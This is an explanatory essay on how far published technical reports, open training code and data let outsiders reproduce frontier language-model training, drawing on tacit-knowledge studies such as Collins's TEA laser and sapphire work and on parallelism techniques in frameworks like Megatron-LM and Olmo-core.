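# How far open model reports and public training code let outsiders reproduce frontier AI training

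## What training a frontier model involves and how much of it gets published

A large language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word or part of a word. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the predictions. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. Few companies make frontier models, and those that do keep much of their method secret.

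Other developers publish a good deal. Many release a technical report, which describes how they built and tested a model. Some also release the training code or the data, and a few have kept public logs while the work was under way. It is hard to say how much this would help a competent outsider reproduce the training. Some of what a training team knows is tacit, meaning that its members haven't written it down or couldn't, and what they have written down is useful only to someone with enough chips to apply it. Judging a particular release first requires knowing the steps in a training run and which of them the release covers.

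### The stages of a training run

Instella, a 3-billion-parameter language model from the chipmaker AMD, is a convenient example because its developers published almost every step of its training. The model is small, but its training steps came in much the same order as a large model's.

To train a model, developers first collect text, most of it from crawls of the public web. They then remove duplicates, spam and poor pages, and choose the proportions of web text, code, books and scientific papers. *Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that AMD's team skipped most of this work by using a ready-made public mix of two existing collections, DCLM-baseline and Dolma 1.7. The team also started from the public training code of OLMo, a model family from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

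The architecture is the arrangement of calculations that a model applies to each token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. In each layer, a token first draws on information from earlier tokens (attention) and is then processed separately. Instella has 36 layers. Some architectural choices are made only to keep training from going wrong. Developers watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss should fall steadily, but sometimes it rises sharply, and such a loss spike can ruin a run. To help prevent such problems, Liu and colleagues used QK-Norm, an extra step that keeps attention from concentrating too heavily on a few tokens.

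Before a large training run, a team tests its ideas on small models. In an ablation, it changes one choice, keeps the rest fixed and measures the difference. Such tests can require little computing power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a 2025 analysis by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. About half of those innovations took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. But small tests can mislead. Scher also cites engineers' reports that many ideas that do well at small scale do poorly at large scale, so teams need larger experiments too. A record of failed experiments is therefore useful to outsiders, who cannot tell from the final recipe alone which promising changes the team tried and dropped.

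Pre-training takes up most of the computation in a run like Instella's. In this stage the model processes most of the text, in batches. After each batch, the software computes how a small change in each parameter would have changed the loss, then updates all the parameters slightly to reduce it. Instella's main run covered 4.07 trillion tokens on 128 AMD chips. With batches of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, that comes to about 970,000 of these updates. Frontier runs need thousands of chips, and dividing one model's training among them (parallelism) is its own engineering specialty.

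In mid-training the developer switches to a smaller, higher-quality data mix, often heavy on mathematics and reasoning. Liu and colleagues, who call this a second stage of pre-training, used 58 billion tokens. They ran the stage three times with different random seeds and merged the three resulting models into one. A small part of the mix was synthetic. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model from Alibaba, turned school maths problems into short programs, which generated new problems with reliable answers when given new numbers. So even a release that its makers call fully open relied on a model whose training data Alibaba has not published.

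At this point a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do so, using demonstrations, preferences and rewards. For Instella, the demonstrations were 2.3 million instructions with good responses, and the preferences were examples of better and worse answers, used to make the better kind more likely. For a separate mathematics version, AMD's team added reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. When an automatic check can score the answers, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

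Developers evaluate a model throughout training, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions such as GSM8K (school mathematics) or MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). A score means less if the training data included the same questions or very similar ones. The problems that Alibaba's model rewrote for Instella came from GSM8K's training set. This is legitimate because the test questions are separate, but readers who know about it will probably discount Instella's GSM8K score a little, an adjustment they can't make for a model whose developer keeps the data private.

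### How much computation a run takes

Engineers estimate the size of a run with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter for every token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. Instella's main run therefore took roughly 6 × 3 billion parameters × 4.07 trillion tokens, or 7.3 × 10²² FLOP. The three mid-training runs together added about 4 percent.

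In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, which are called the active parameters. If a model has 100 billion parameters and 10 billion of them are active for any one token, the number to use in the rule is 10 billion.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, some 55 times Instella's main run. The formula is rough because it ignores the part of attention's compute that grows with the length of the text. More importantly, it covers only the run that produced the model, and leaves out the ablations, the abandoned attempts and the answers that a model has to generate during reinforcement learning. An outsider who budgets by the formula alone will therefore underestimate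 the compute needed.

### Four degrees of openness

Developers differ in how much of this chain they publish. People can use a closed model through a website or a programming interface, but its developer discloses little about how it was made. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as Llama or Qwen, which usually comes with a technical report but without the training data or the full training code. A fully open model, such as OLMo, comes with its weights, data, code, recipes and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. In open development, the team also publishes its plans, experiments, failures and live logs while the model is training, so outsiders see decisions before the results are known.

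Large companies seem to be disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment led from Stanford, gives an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, with training data and training compute among the most opaque areas. Some of the fall may come from new questions and newly added companies rather than a change in disclosure habits. Stanford CRFM's web page for the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gives Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three other companies a score of zero for information about the model itself, a category that includes basic details such as its size and architecture.

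For someone who wants to repeat the work, the label on a release matters less than its contents. Seven kinds of material are worth checking for:

| Material | What it includes | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The text, its sources, the proportions and the filters | Without it nobody can rerun the recipe or look for leaked test questions |
| Code | Programs for preparing data, training and testing | Written descriptions leave out many small choices |
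| Settings | Layer counts, batch sizes, the size of each adjustment | Poor values waste a run or wreck it |
| Infrastructure | Chips, network, division of the work, handling of breakdowns | Large runs depend on keeping thousands of chips busy |
| Stability measures | Steps that prevent or repair loss spikes | Some problems appear only at full size |
| Failed experiments | Ideas the team dropped, and the reasons | They save others from paying for the same mistakes |
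| Post-training material | Demonstrations, preference data, problems and automatic checks | Much of a model's usefulness comes from this stage |

Two public indexes score how open models are. As of August 2026, the European Open Source AI Index covers 12 features of each model: five on the availability of data, weights and training code, six on documentation and one on licences. Its founders, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), argue that openness, like press freedom, has several parts and comes in degrees, so labelling a model "open" or "closed" tells a user little. The index's compilers also distinguish levels of data disclosure by their use. For instance, a list of sources mainly helps people checking rights, while someone trying to replicate a model needs the filtering method.

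The other index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Under its *Openness Index Methodology*, assessors give up to 3 points for each of six components: access to the weights, the weights' licence, access to the data, the data's licence, disclosure of methods, and release of the training code. They then convert the total out of 18 to a score out of 100. In the *Openness Index* on 5 December 2026, the top-scoring models, including Ai2's Olmo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus, had 89, having lost points only on data licences. OpenAI's o3 had 6.

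These totals need careful reading because a developer who releases the weights under a permissive licence and discloses nothing about training already earns 33. The component scores are more informative. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Specification V1.0* gives DeepSeek V3.2 as an example of a model that scores 0 out of 3 for pre-training data and 2 out of 3 for disclosure of methods, which is roughly what "open-weight with a report" means in practice. Neither index scores the publication of failed experiments or live logs, so readers cannot tell from a high score whether a model was developed openly or fully released after the fact.

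### Three senses of "reproduce"

Reproduction in the narrowest sense means rerunning a published recipe with the same data, code and settings to see whether a similar model comes out. Only a fully open release allows this. Even then, the copy will rarely match the original exactly, because different chips and software round and add numbers in slightly different ways, so researchers compare loss curves and benchmark scores. A successful rerun is good evidence that the recipe is complete, but much weaker evidence that the people who ran it could have changed any of it and still succeeded.

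An outsider can also try to match a published model's performance by a different route, supplying whatever the original developer kept back, typically the data. Instella, a 3-billion-parameter model from AMD, is a modest example. Liu and colleagues used Ai2's code and public data to get results competitive with open-weight models of similar size, most of whose makers had not disclosed their data or recipes. This is stronger evidence of skill than a rerun would be. But AMD designs AI chips and had plenty of them, and success with a model this small is little evidence of who could do the same with a hundred times the compute.

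Matching today's frontier is hardest, because the frontier advances while others try to catch up, and the leading companies disclose least about their newest methods. Scher expects that if those companies neither published nor leaked, outsiders would have only what the open-source community knows, "perhaps several months behind the frontier". Fully open models have trailed by more than that on some measures. A more realistic goal is a near-frontier model, one within about a year or two of the leaders on some stated measure. People can easily confuse these senses of reproduction and mistake a successful rerun of a small model's training for evidence that anybody could now build a frontier model.

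### Why governments might care

Some proposals for an international halt to advanced AI count on experts being rare. One is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. Article IX of the treaty provides for interviews with people who have worked on restricted research, monitoring of their employment, and resident auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably hundreds are critical, whereas millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. If published know-how lets many of those millions do what the 5,000 do, the scheme fails. Scher later put the relevant group in the tens of thousands, and warned that AI systems able to do research would change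 the situation anyway. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that each large project involves so many people (287 named contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 1,254 for Google's Gemini) that somebody is likely to talk, or to slip up in an interview. That argument hardly depends on the number of experts in the world, but good public code could still weaken it by letting a smaller team do the job.

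Governments also have little control over knowledge once it is published. US export regulations don't cover unclassified technology or software that is public without limits on passing it on, and a post on an open website is enough (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*, as of 13 August 2026). The exceptions concern some encryption software and files for making firearms. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a control on model weights, but it applied only to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The department never enforced the framework, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November. Governments can more easily restrict a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the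 developer can switch it off, which no one can do with a training recipe that people have already downloaded. In June 2026 the department demanded a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

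## The TEA laser: when a published description was not enough

A training recipe is useful to outsiders only if its developers wrote down enough of what they knew. Sociologists have studied this problem since the early 1970s, when Harry Collins interviewed physicists who were trying to copy a new kind of laser, the TEA laser. None of them succeeded from publications alone.

### Seven laboratories and a cheap laser

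A gas laser can produce more power at higher gas pressure, but the electric current that excites the gas then tends to arc instead of spreading evenly. In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending very short pulses of current across the laser instead of along it. The work stayed secret until early 1970, when the laboratory announced the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, put the cost of the equipment at only £500 to £2,000, and reckoned that anybody who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

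In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Five were university physics departments and two belonged to the government, including a defence laboratory that he calls Grimbledon. He found them by asking each laboratory to name others, then looked for any he had missed by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searching grant applications and citations. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that the technique had come from.

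Most of the British scientists first heard of the laser from a short item in *New Scientist* in January 1970. The first journal article followed in June with more detail, and about thirteen papers citing it came out every quarter after that. Several laboratories tried to build the laser from written sources such as these, preprints and internal reports, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded with written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Collins counted twelve links through which the technique spread, and in four of them somebody had gone to work at the source laboratory for a time.

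Talking to a well-informed person was not enough either. Every laboratory that passed on the technique had a working laser. Two attempts to learn it failed when the source "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

The articles fell short partly because their authors deliberately left information out. The early ones mainly established who had been first, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". In person, scientists who saw each other as competitors would answer questions truthfully but volunteer nothing, which is an effective way to withhold information from a newcomer who doesn't know what to ask. Authors could close gaps of this sort by publishing everything.

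Other gaps would have remained, because the builders did not fully understand their own lasers. One laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant, and a Canadian scientist noticed this only because of his previous experience. The source laboratory also supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which proved unnecessary. One laboratory found such machining impossible, but another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins thought that the first laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours.

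Collins acknowledged limits to this finding. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version of the laser, so a group could plausibly have developed it independently. He had also picked a new, experimental field, where unwritten skill should be unusually easy to see. And by 1974 a much fuller article had come out, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory was working from it, but had first phoned the authors and changed its electrode material as a result. Collins did not yet know how that attempt would end. His evidence that written descriptions were not enough is therefore strong for thin publications but much weaker for thorough ones.

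### The sapphire measurements

Collins's later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), concerns a method that its inventors had described in a book. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals could have a quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million. Q measures how slowly a vibration dies away, so a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists designing gravitational wave detectors wanted mirrors with a high Q. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, but nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million until 1999, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian results.

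In the summer of 1998 the Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They measured no high Q on either visit. The Glasgow team then worked alone with a Russian crystal for three weeks, tried 20 ways of suspending it, and measured a Q no higher than 20 million. Checkhov then looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. The Glasgow physicists still believed him because they had seen how carefully he worked. He came back with another crystal in 1999, and in June, after another week, they measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

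To make the measurement, a physicist hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and times the decay. Any energy that leaks into the thread or its clamp makes the reading too low. Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that visits can pass on, and he assigns several of the Glasgow examples to more than one kind.

| Kind | Why readers don't get it | Example from the sapphire work |
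|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The authors hold it back, or the journal has no room for it | Trial runs need only a rougher vacuum, which halves the pumping time |
| Mismatched salience | Expert and newcomer pay attention to different things | A very short thread wastes fewer attempts |
| Ostensive | People can show it but have no exact words for it | The right amount of grease on the thread |
| Unrecognised | The expert does it without realising that it matters | Parts of the choice of thread and the clamping |
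| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak their own language | None, since both teams shared the same scientific background |

Some of this was already in print. The Moscow team's book mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. It also had a diagram with a very short thread, but a reader could easily take the diagram as only schematic. The Glasgow team had been using long steel wires and a different grease. Checkhov used fine silk and sometimes greased it by running it behind his ear. This turned out to work only for people with the right type of skin.

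The Glasgow physicists said they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a value once several runs agreed, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days. Collins therefore suggested that scientists publish how hard a result was to get. In his imaginary example, a team reports that its first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven runs. A reader with these figures would know not to give up after twenty runs. In model training, a public log of failed runs can provide the same information.

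The case doesn't isolate the effect of personal contact. A poor crystal explains at least some of the failure, and an Australian group briefly mentioned repeating the Russian result independently in July 1999, using tungsten wire. Glasgow learned the method through personal contact, but that may not have been the only way to learn it.

### What "tacit" means

The term goes back to the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". In one of his examples, a carpenter driving in a nail concentrates on the nail and is only dimly aware of the hammer, although that awareness guides his hand. As Kimble explains in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, Polanyi thought that even a formula or a map meant nothing without a reader's tacit ability to use it, and he did not divide knowledge into separate tacit and explicit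 types. Later writers on management mostly dropped this point and used "tacit" for whatever had not been written down.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps it tacit. Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, explains the scheme with medical examples, but it fits model training too.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because they are secretive or busy, or because they assume everyone knows it. An example would be a team's reason for dropping a promising data filter, if everyone on the team remembers it and nobody wrote it down. *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on knowledge-sharing in organisations, gives the reasons for design decisions and the memory of past failures as typical cases. It says employees don't share this knowledge because they lack time and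 often don't know who could use it.

Somatic tacit knowledge, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, depends on the abilities and limits of the human body and brain. Model training involves less of it than work in a physics laboratory does. But an experienced engineer may glance at a set of graphs and sense that a run is going wrong before she can say which graph showed it. Collins holds that science could in principle make such knowledge explicit, and a statistical alarm might well detect the same problem.

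Collective tacit knowledge depends on social judgements that vary with the context, so Collins argues that no set of rules could ever capture it. A model developer uses it to choose the more tactful of two answers when making preference data for post-training. Henry, writing in 2011, doubted that a machine could reliably recognise a rash that kept changing shape and place. Neural networks have since learned to make many judgements of this sort from examples, without anyone stating the rules. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, in the sense of implicit rules that affect their behaviour. Collins could still be right about written rules, but anyone can copy an open-weight model and use it to grade answers or filter text, so developers can now get some of this judgement without visiting the people who have it.

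If tacit knowledge exists only in people, it can be lost. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, later designers would have to do something more like reinventing the weapons than copying them. They say a technology can be uninvented in this "important (though qualified)" sense, qualified because the textbook physics would survive. In a newspaper summary of their work, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they add that the American laboratories had put much of their understanding into very large computer programs, but that the designers they interviewed insisted these programs did not replace human judgement. This point about knowledge is also relevant to AI, because a company's training code could still exist after the team that knew why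 it was written that way has gone.

### The economists' reply

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, the economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue that people use the word "tacit" far too freely. In Kimble's account, they set aside knowledge that nobody could ever put into words as "not very interesting" and concentrate on knowledge that people could write down but haven't. Whether people write it down depends on the costs and benefits. Somebody has to invent a vocabulary, settle disagreements and keep the documents up to date. If the result is of little use to the people who would pay for this work, the knowledge stays unwritten, and an observer may call it tacit even though it just wasn't worth writing down.

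Cowan and colleagues also describe groups that know their written source, or "codebook," so well that they never open it. A visitor who sees them working without instructions concludes that their skill is tacit. This could easily happen with model training. A team may never discuss why it starts a run with small adjustments and gradually makes them larger, because all its members learned this from the same papers.

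The economists' reply fits part of the laser story. Competing scientists had good reason to withhold details, and a detailed article appeared once somebody had a reason to write proper instructions. Even the grease on the sapphire thread might have been measurable with a sensitive enough balance, had anyone cared to weigh it. The transformer is harder for the economists to explain, because nobody could have paid to have its importance written down before someone had noticed it.

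Kimble also raises a more general objection, taken from Paul Duguid. A codebook has to be interpreted, and if the instructions for interpreting it go into a second codebook, that one will need a third. In practice, this ends when readers have enough background to interpret a codebook without another one. Cowan and colleagues accept that what is codified for one person may be tacit for another and incomprehensible to a third. Whether a training recipe is complete therefore depends on who is using it. A recipe that is enough for a few thousand experienced engineers may be useless to millions of people with a basic technical knowledge of AI.

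### What each side predicts for model training

If Collins's laser is a good guide, a team with the report, the data and the code but no experienced staff should still fail, or lose months to problems the documents don't cover. Teams that succeed should turn out to have hired or consulted people who had trained similar models. If the economists are right, failures should come from information that could have been written down but was left out, such as the data mix, and should stop once the developer publishes it. Outsiders should also do better when a company profits from publishing, for instance when a chipmaker releases recipes to attract customers.

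Employers may pay researchers high salaries for skill that nobody could write down or for secrets that nobody has published, so the salaries don't show which explanation is right. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that non-disclosure agreements can protect specific information but don't stop general expertise from moving when researchers change jobs. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), which is about companies in general, warns that such expertise may depend so heavily on one firm's circumstances that it loses value elsewhere.

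Several features of model training support the economists' view. Code runs exactly as written, so even a stranger who downloads it also gets the settings whose importance nobody has noticed, as if the laser had come with the right transformer. This works less well when the newcomer has different chips or a different network and has to rewrite parts of the code.

Feedback is also much better than it was in Glasgow, where a low reading could mean a bad crystal, the wrong thread or a false claim from Moscow. An outsider who has the loss curve of an earlier run can compare it with their own within hours. If the developer released the weights, the outsider also knows that the original model exists. But a poor choice of data may show up only in later tests, not in the loss.

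Practice, however, costs far more in frontier AI than it did with the TEA laser. Physicists who failed with a £2,000 laser could try again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, rising about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and concludes that independent replication is prohibitively expensive. Outsiders can learn from their mistakes on small models, but few can afford to do so at full size. This matters most for choosing experiments, because teams have to guess which small-scale gains will survive in a large run, and they probably guess better after seeing many large runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that modern language models, scaling laws (formulas that predict how performance improves with size) and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had far more computing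 power than most of their rivals.

Judgment about which warning signs matter may be just as hard to publish. A public log, like the one Meta's researchers kept for OPT-175B in 2021 and 2022, can record each loss spike that worried the team and what they did about it, but it is less likely to include the odd-looking graphs that experienced people ignored. Evidence from ordinary software companies suggests that working code does not remove this problem. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) reports that studies of newly hired developers find the main barrier is picking up tacit knowledge rather than technical setup. But those developers were joining companies with private habits, and a release written for outsiders should be easier to follow. Google's rerun of Ai2's Olmo 3 is a more direct test.

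AI itself may make tacit knowledge less of a barrier. Cowan and Foray (1997), in *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, argued that new technology was generally making knowledge cheaper to write down. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes a language model that studies what experts do and explains the underlying knowledge to novices. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues instead that the structure of tacit knowledge makes it impossible to write down, however good the tools become. Even if that is right, it would give the leading companies little protection, since an AI system that had picked up the skill could use it without explaining it.

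Both theories allow difficult techniques to become routine. Collins mentions that experiments are eventually packaged in "turnkey" form, so users no longer need the original skill. The economists argue that writing a practice down is most worthwhile once it has settled, because until then the documents are always out of date. Outsiders should therefore find the training methods of a few years ago fairly easy to reproduce and the newest ones hard. Training frameworks, the software that spreads one model's training over many chips, are the field's closest equivalent to a turnkey package.

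## Megatron-LM and its successors: what public training code contains

Nvidia released Megatron-LM, one of the most influential training frameworks, in 2019. Anyone can now download several frameworks that developers have used to train very large models. These give newcomers tested code for much of the hardest engineering, but on unfamiliar hardware the code may at first run at a tenth of the speed that experts later achieve.

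### Why one chip is not enough

A chip that trains a model has to store much more than the parameters. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, adds up the memory for Marin 535B, a 535-billion-parameter model that the organisation Open Athena trained in public in 2026. In a common setup, each parameter takes up 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient (how much the loss would change if the parameter changed), 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter, and 8 for two running averages, computed from past gradients, that an optimizer called Adam uses to set the size of each update.

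The total is almost 8 TiB (1 TiB is 1,024 GiB, or about 1.1 trillion bytes). One Nvidia B200 chip has 185 GiB of memory, so it takes at least 44 chips just to store this. The chips also need room for activations, the intermediate results used to compute how to adjust the parameters. Marin's actual requirement was probably closer to 6 TiB. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the run mostly used a variant of another optimizer, Muon, which keeps one running average instead of two.

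The other reason is time. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a model that uses 23 billion parameters for each token and a plan to train it on 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or more than 30 years on a single B200 running at its theoretical top speed.

But chips that share a model have to exchange data constantly, over links of very different speeds. In Marin's cluster, a chip could send up to 900 gigabytes a second to chips in the same rack but only 50 to chips in other racks. Much of the skill in large-scale training is in dividing the work so that the heaviest traffic stays on the fast links.

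### Copying the model or sharding it

In data parallelism, every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The chips average their gradients before each update, so all the copies stay identical. They exchange an amount of data proportional to the model's size, but only once per update. The method fails when a copy no longer fits on one chip, as with Marin. Adding chips also stops helping much once the batch has to become very large, because beyond a certain size a larger batch barely improves each update.

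It is wasteful for every chip to store the same optimizer data. In 2020 researchers at Microsoft published ZeRO, which removes the duplication in three stages. At each stage the chips shard more of the data, meaning that each one stores only its own slice. Engineers now usually call the last stage fully sharded data parallelism, or FSDP, after the version in PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. With 16 bytes per parameter, the memory needed on each chip works out as follows:

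| What the chips shard | Bytes per parameter on each of N chips | Marin 535B on 64 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain data parallelism) | 16 | 7,970 GiB per chip |
| Precise copies and running averages (ZeRO stage 1) | 4 + 12/N | 2,090 GiB per chip |
| The same, plus gradients (stage 2) | 2 + 14/N | 1,110 GiB per chip |
| Everything (stage 3, or FSDP) | 16/N | 125 GiB per chip |

Only full sharding brings the memory needed per chip below a B200's 185 GiB, but it makes the chips send each other far more data. Before a chip computes a layer, it gathers that layer's parameters from all the others, and it deletes them afterwards to free memory. It has to gather them again for the next microbatch, the portion of the batch that a chip processes at one time.

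Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, measured this overhead on eight Nvidia B300 chips at Ai2, using a model with 19 billion parameters, about 3.2 billion of them active. They increased the batch from about 131,000 tokens to 4.2 million by adding microbatches. Training speed rose from 25 to 41 percent of the chips' peak with plain data parallelism, but only from 26 to 30 percent with FSDP. When they made the model larger, plain data parallelism ran out of memory and FSDP did not. Each result came from a single run, so the one-point difference at the smaller batch size is weak evidence that FSDP was faster there.

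Discarding activations and recalculating them later can also save memory. When Tao and colleagues did this for every layer, peak memory fell by about a quarter, but tokens processed per second also fell by about a fifth.

### Splitting the model itself

Tensor parallelism divides individual matrix multiplications. In much of a transformer layer, the chip multiplies an input X by a matrix A, applies a simple function f to each number in the result, and multiplies that by a second matrix B. Two chips can share the work if one takes half of A's columns and the matching half of B's rows, and the other takes the rest:

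f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

In tensor parallelism, chips work independently on their shares of a matrix, then add their results. They have to do this in every layer and cannot continue until they have the sum. The method therefore works well only between chips with very fast connections, usually those in the same server. If a matrix is split among too many chips, each share also becomes too small to keep a chip busy. Tao and colleagues do not use tensor parallelism, because the separate pieces of their models already fit on single chips and the extra traffic would compete with other traffic on the fast links.

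Pipeline parallelism assigns a series of consecutive layers, called a stage, to each chip or group of chips. The stages pass each other only activations and the gradients of those activations, so this traffic is light enough for slower links. The drawback is idle time. The last stage cannot start until the first microbatch has gone through all the earlier stages, and the first stage has to wait at the end for the last gradients to come back. With p equally fast stages and m microbatches, each stage works for as long as m microbatches take and waits for as long as p − 1 take:

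idle time ÷ working time = (p − 1) / m

For 8 stages, this is 7/64, or about 11 percent, with 64 microbatches and 88 percent with only 8. Adding microbatches reduces the waiting, but if the batch size stays the same, each microbatch gets smaller and chips process it less efficiently. Giving each chip several short series of layers instead of one long one also reduces idle time by staggering the work, according to PyTorch's description of training on AMD chips.

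The formula also assumes that all stages are equally fast, but in practice the slowest stage holds up the rest. Tao and colleagues sometimes give the last stage one layer fewer because it also has to turn the final activations into predictions. They decide whether to do this by measuring each stage, since their software has no automatic rule for it.

Context parallelism splits the tokens of a long text across chips. This works for the parts of the model that process each token separately, but attention also uses information from earlier tokens, which may be on other chips. The chips can pass this information around in a ring. They can also exchange data temporarily so that each has the whole text but computes only some of the attention heads, the separate calculations that run in parallel within attention. The extra communication is worthwhile only when texts are long enough to strain the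 chips' memory. Some papers call this method sequence parallelism, a name that others use for a refinement of tensor parallelism.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small learned router picks a few of them for each token. Marin has 384 experts in each layer and uses 8 for each token, plus two that process every token. Under expert parallelism, each chip permanently stores a few of the experts. Each token's activations are sent to the chips that store its experts, and the results are sent back. This happens in every mixture-of-experts layer for every microbatch, so it needs fast links between chips.

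The method works poorly when the router picks the same experts too often, because the chips that hold them are overloaded while the others sit idle. Skiadopoulos, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write that existing systems either drop some of the tokens sent to overloaded experts, which harms learning, or frequently reassign resources among the experts. Developers usually add a penalty to the loss to train the router to spread tokens evenly, but Tao and colleagues describe a run in which the penalty fell while the imbalance grew.

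Large runs combine several of these methods. For a test with 1.2 trillion parameters, Tao and colleagues divided the layers into 8 stages and the experts in each stage among 8 chips. A full set of experts therefore occupied 64 chips, and they ran 8 sets in parallel on 512 chips.

### Measuring efficiency

Engineers compare setups by their model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the hardware's peak speed that goes into useful training:

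MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × one chip's peak FLOP per second)

The documentation for an earlier version of Ai2's *OLMo-core* lists a training speed of 10,000 tokens per second per chip for a 7-billion-parameter model on Nvidia H100s. That is 420 trillion useful operations a second, not counting those spent recalculating activations. It gives a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of about 42 percent, since the H100's peak is roughly 990 trillion. A team with half that MFU needs twice as long for the same run, or twice as many chips.

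Figures from different teams are only roughly comparable. Some teams count the attention work that the simple formula ignores. Chips also have a higher peak speed at lower numerical precision. Tao and colleagues divide by the 16-bit peak even for a run that did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits, so the percentage for that run is higher than it would be against the 8-bit peak.

### From Megatron-LM to Olmo-core 3

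Nvidia's original Megatron-LM paper (Shoeybi et al., 2019) showed how to split transformer layers across chips using tensor parallelism, with small changes to ordinary PyTorch code. The team trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 V100 chips at 15.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Each chip averaged 76 percent of the speed of a single chip working alone.

In 2021 Narayanan and colleagues added pipeline parallelism. They used tensor parallelism inside each server and pipeline parallelism between servers, with data parallelism on top. In a test with a trillion-parameter model, 3,072 A100 chips ran at 52 percent of their peak speed. The team only measured speed and did not train the model to completion, but they published the code and their reasoning for the layout.

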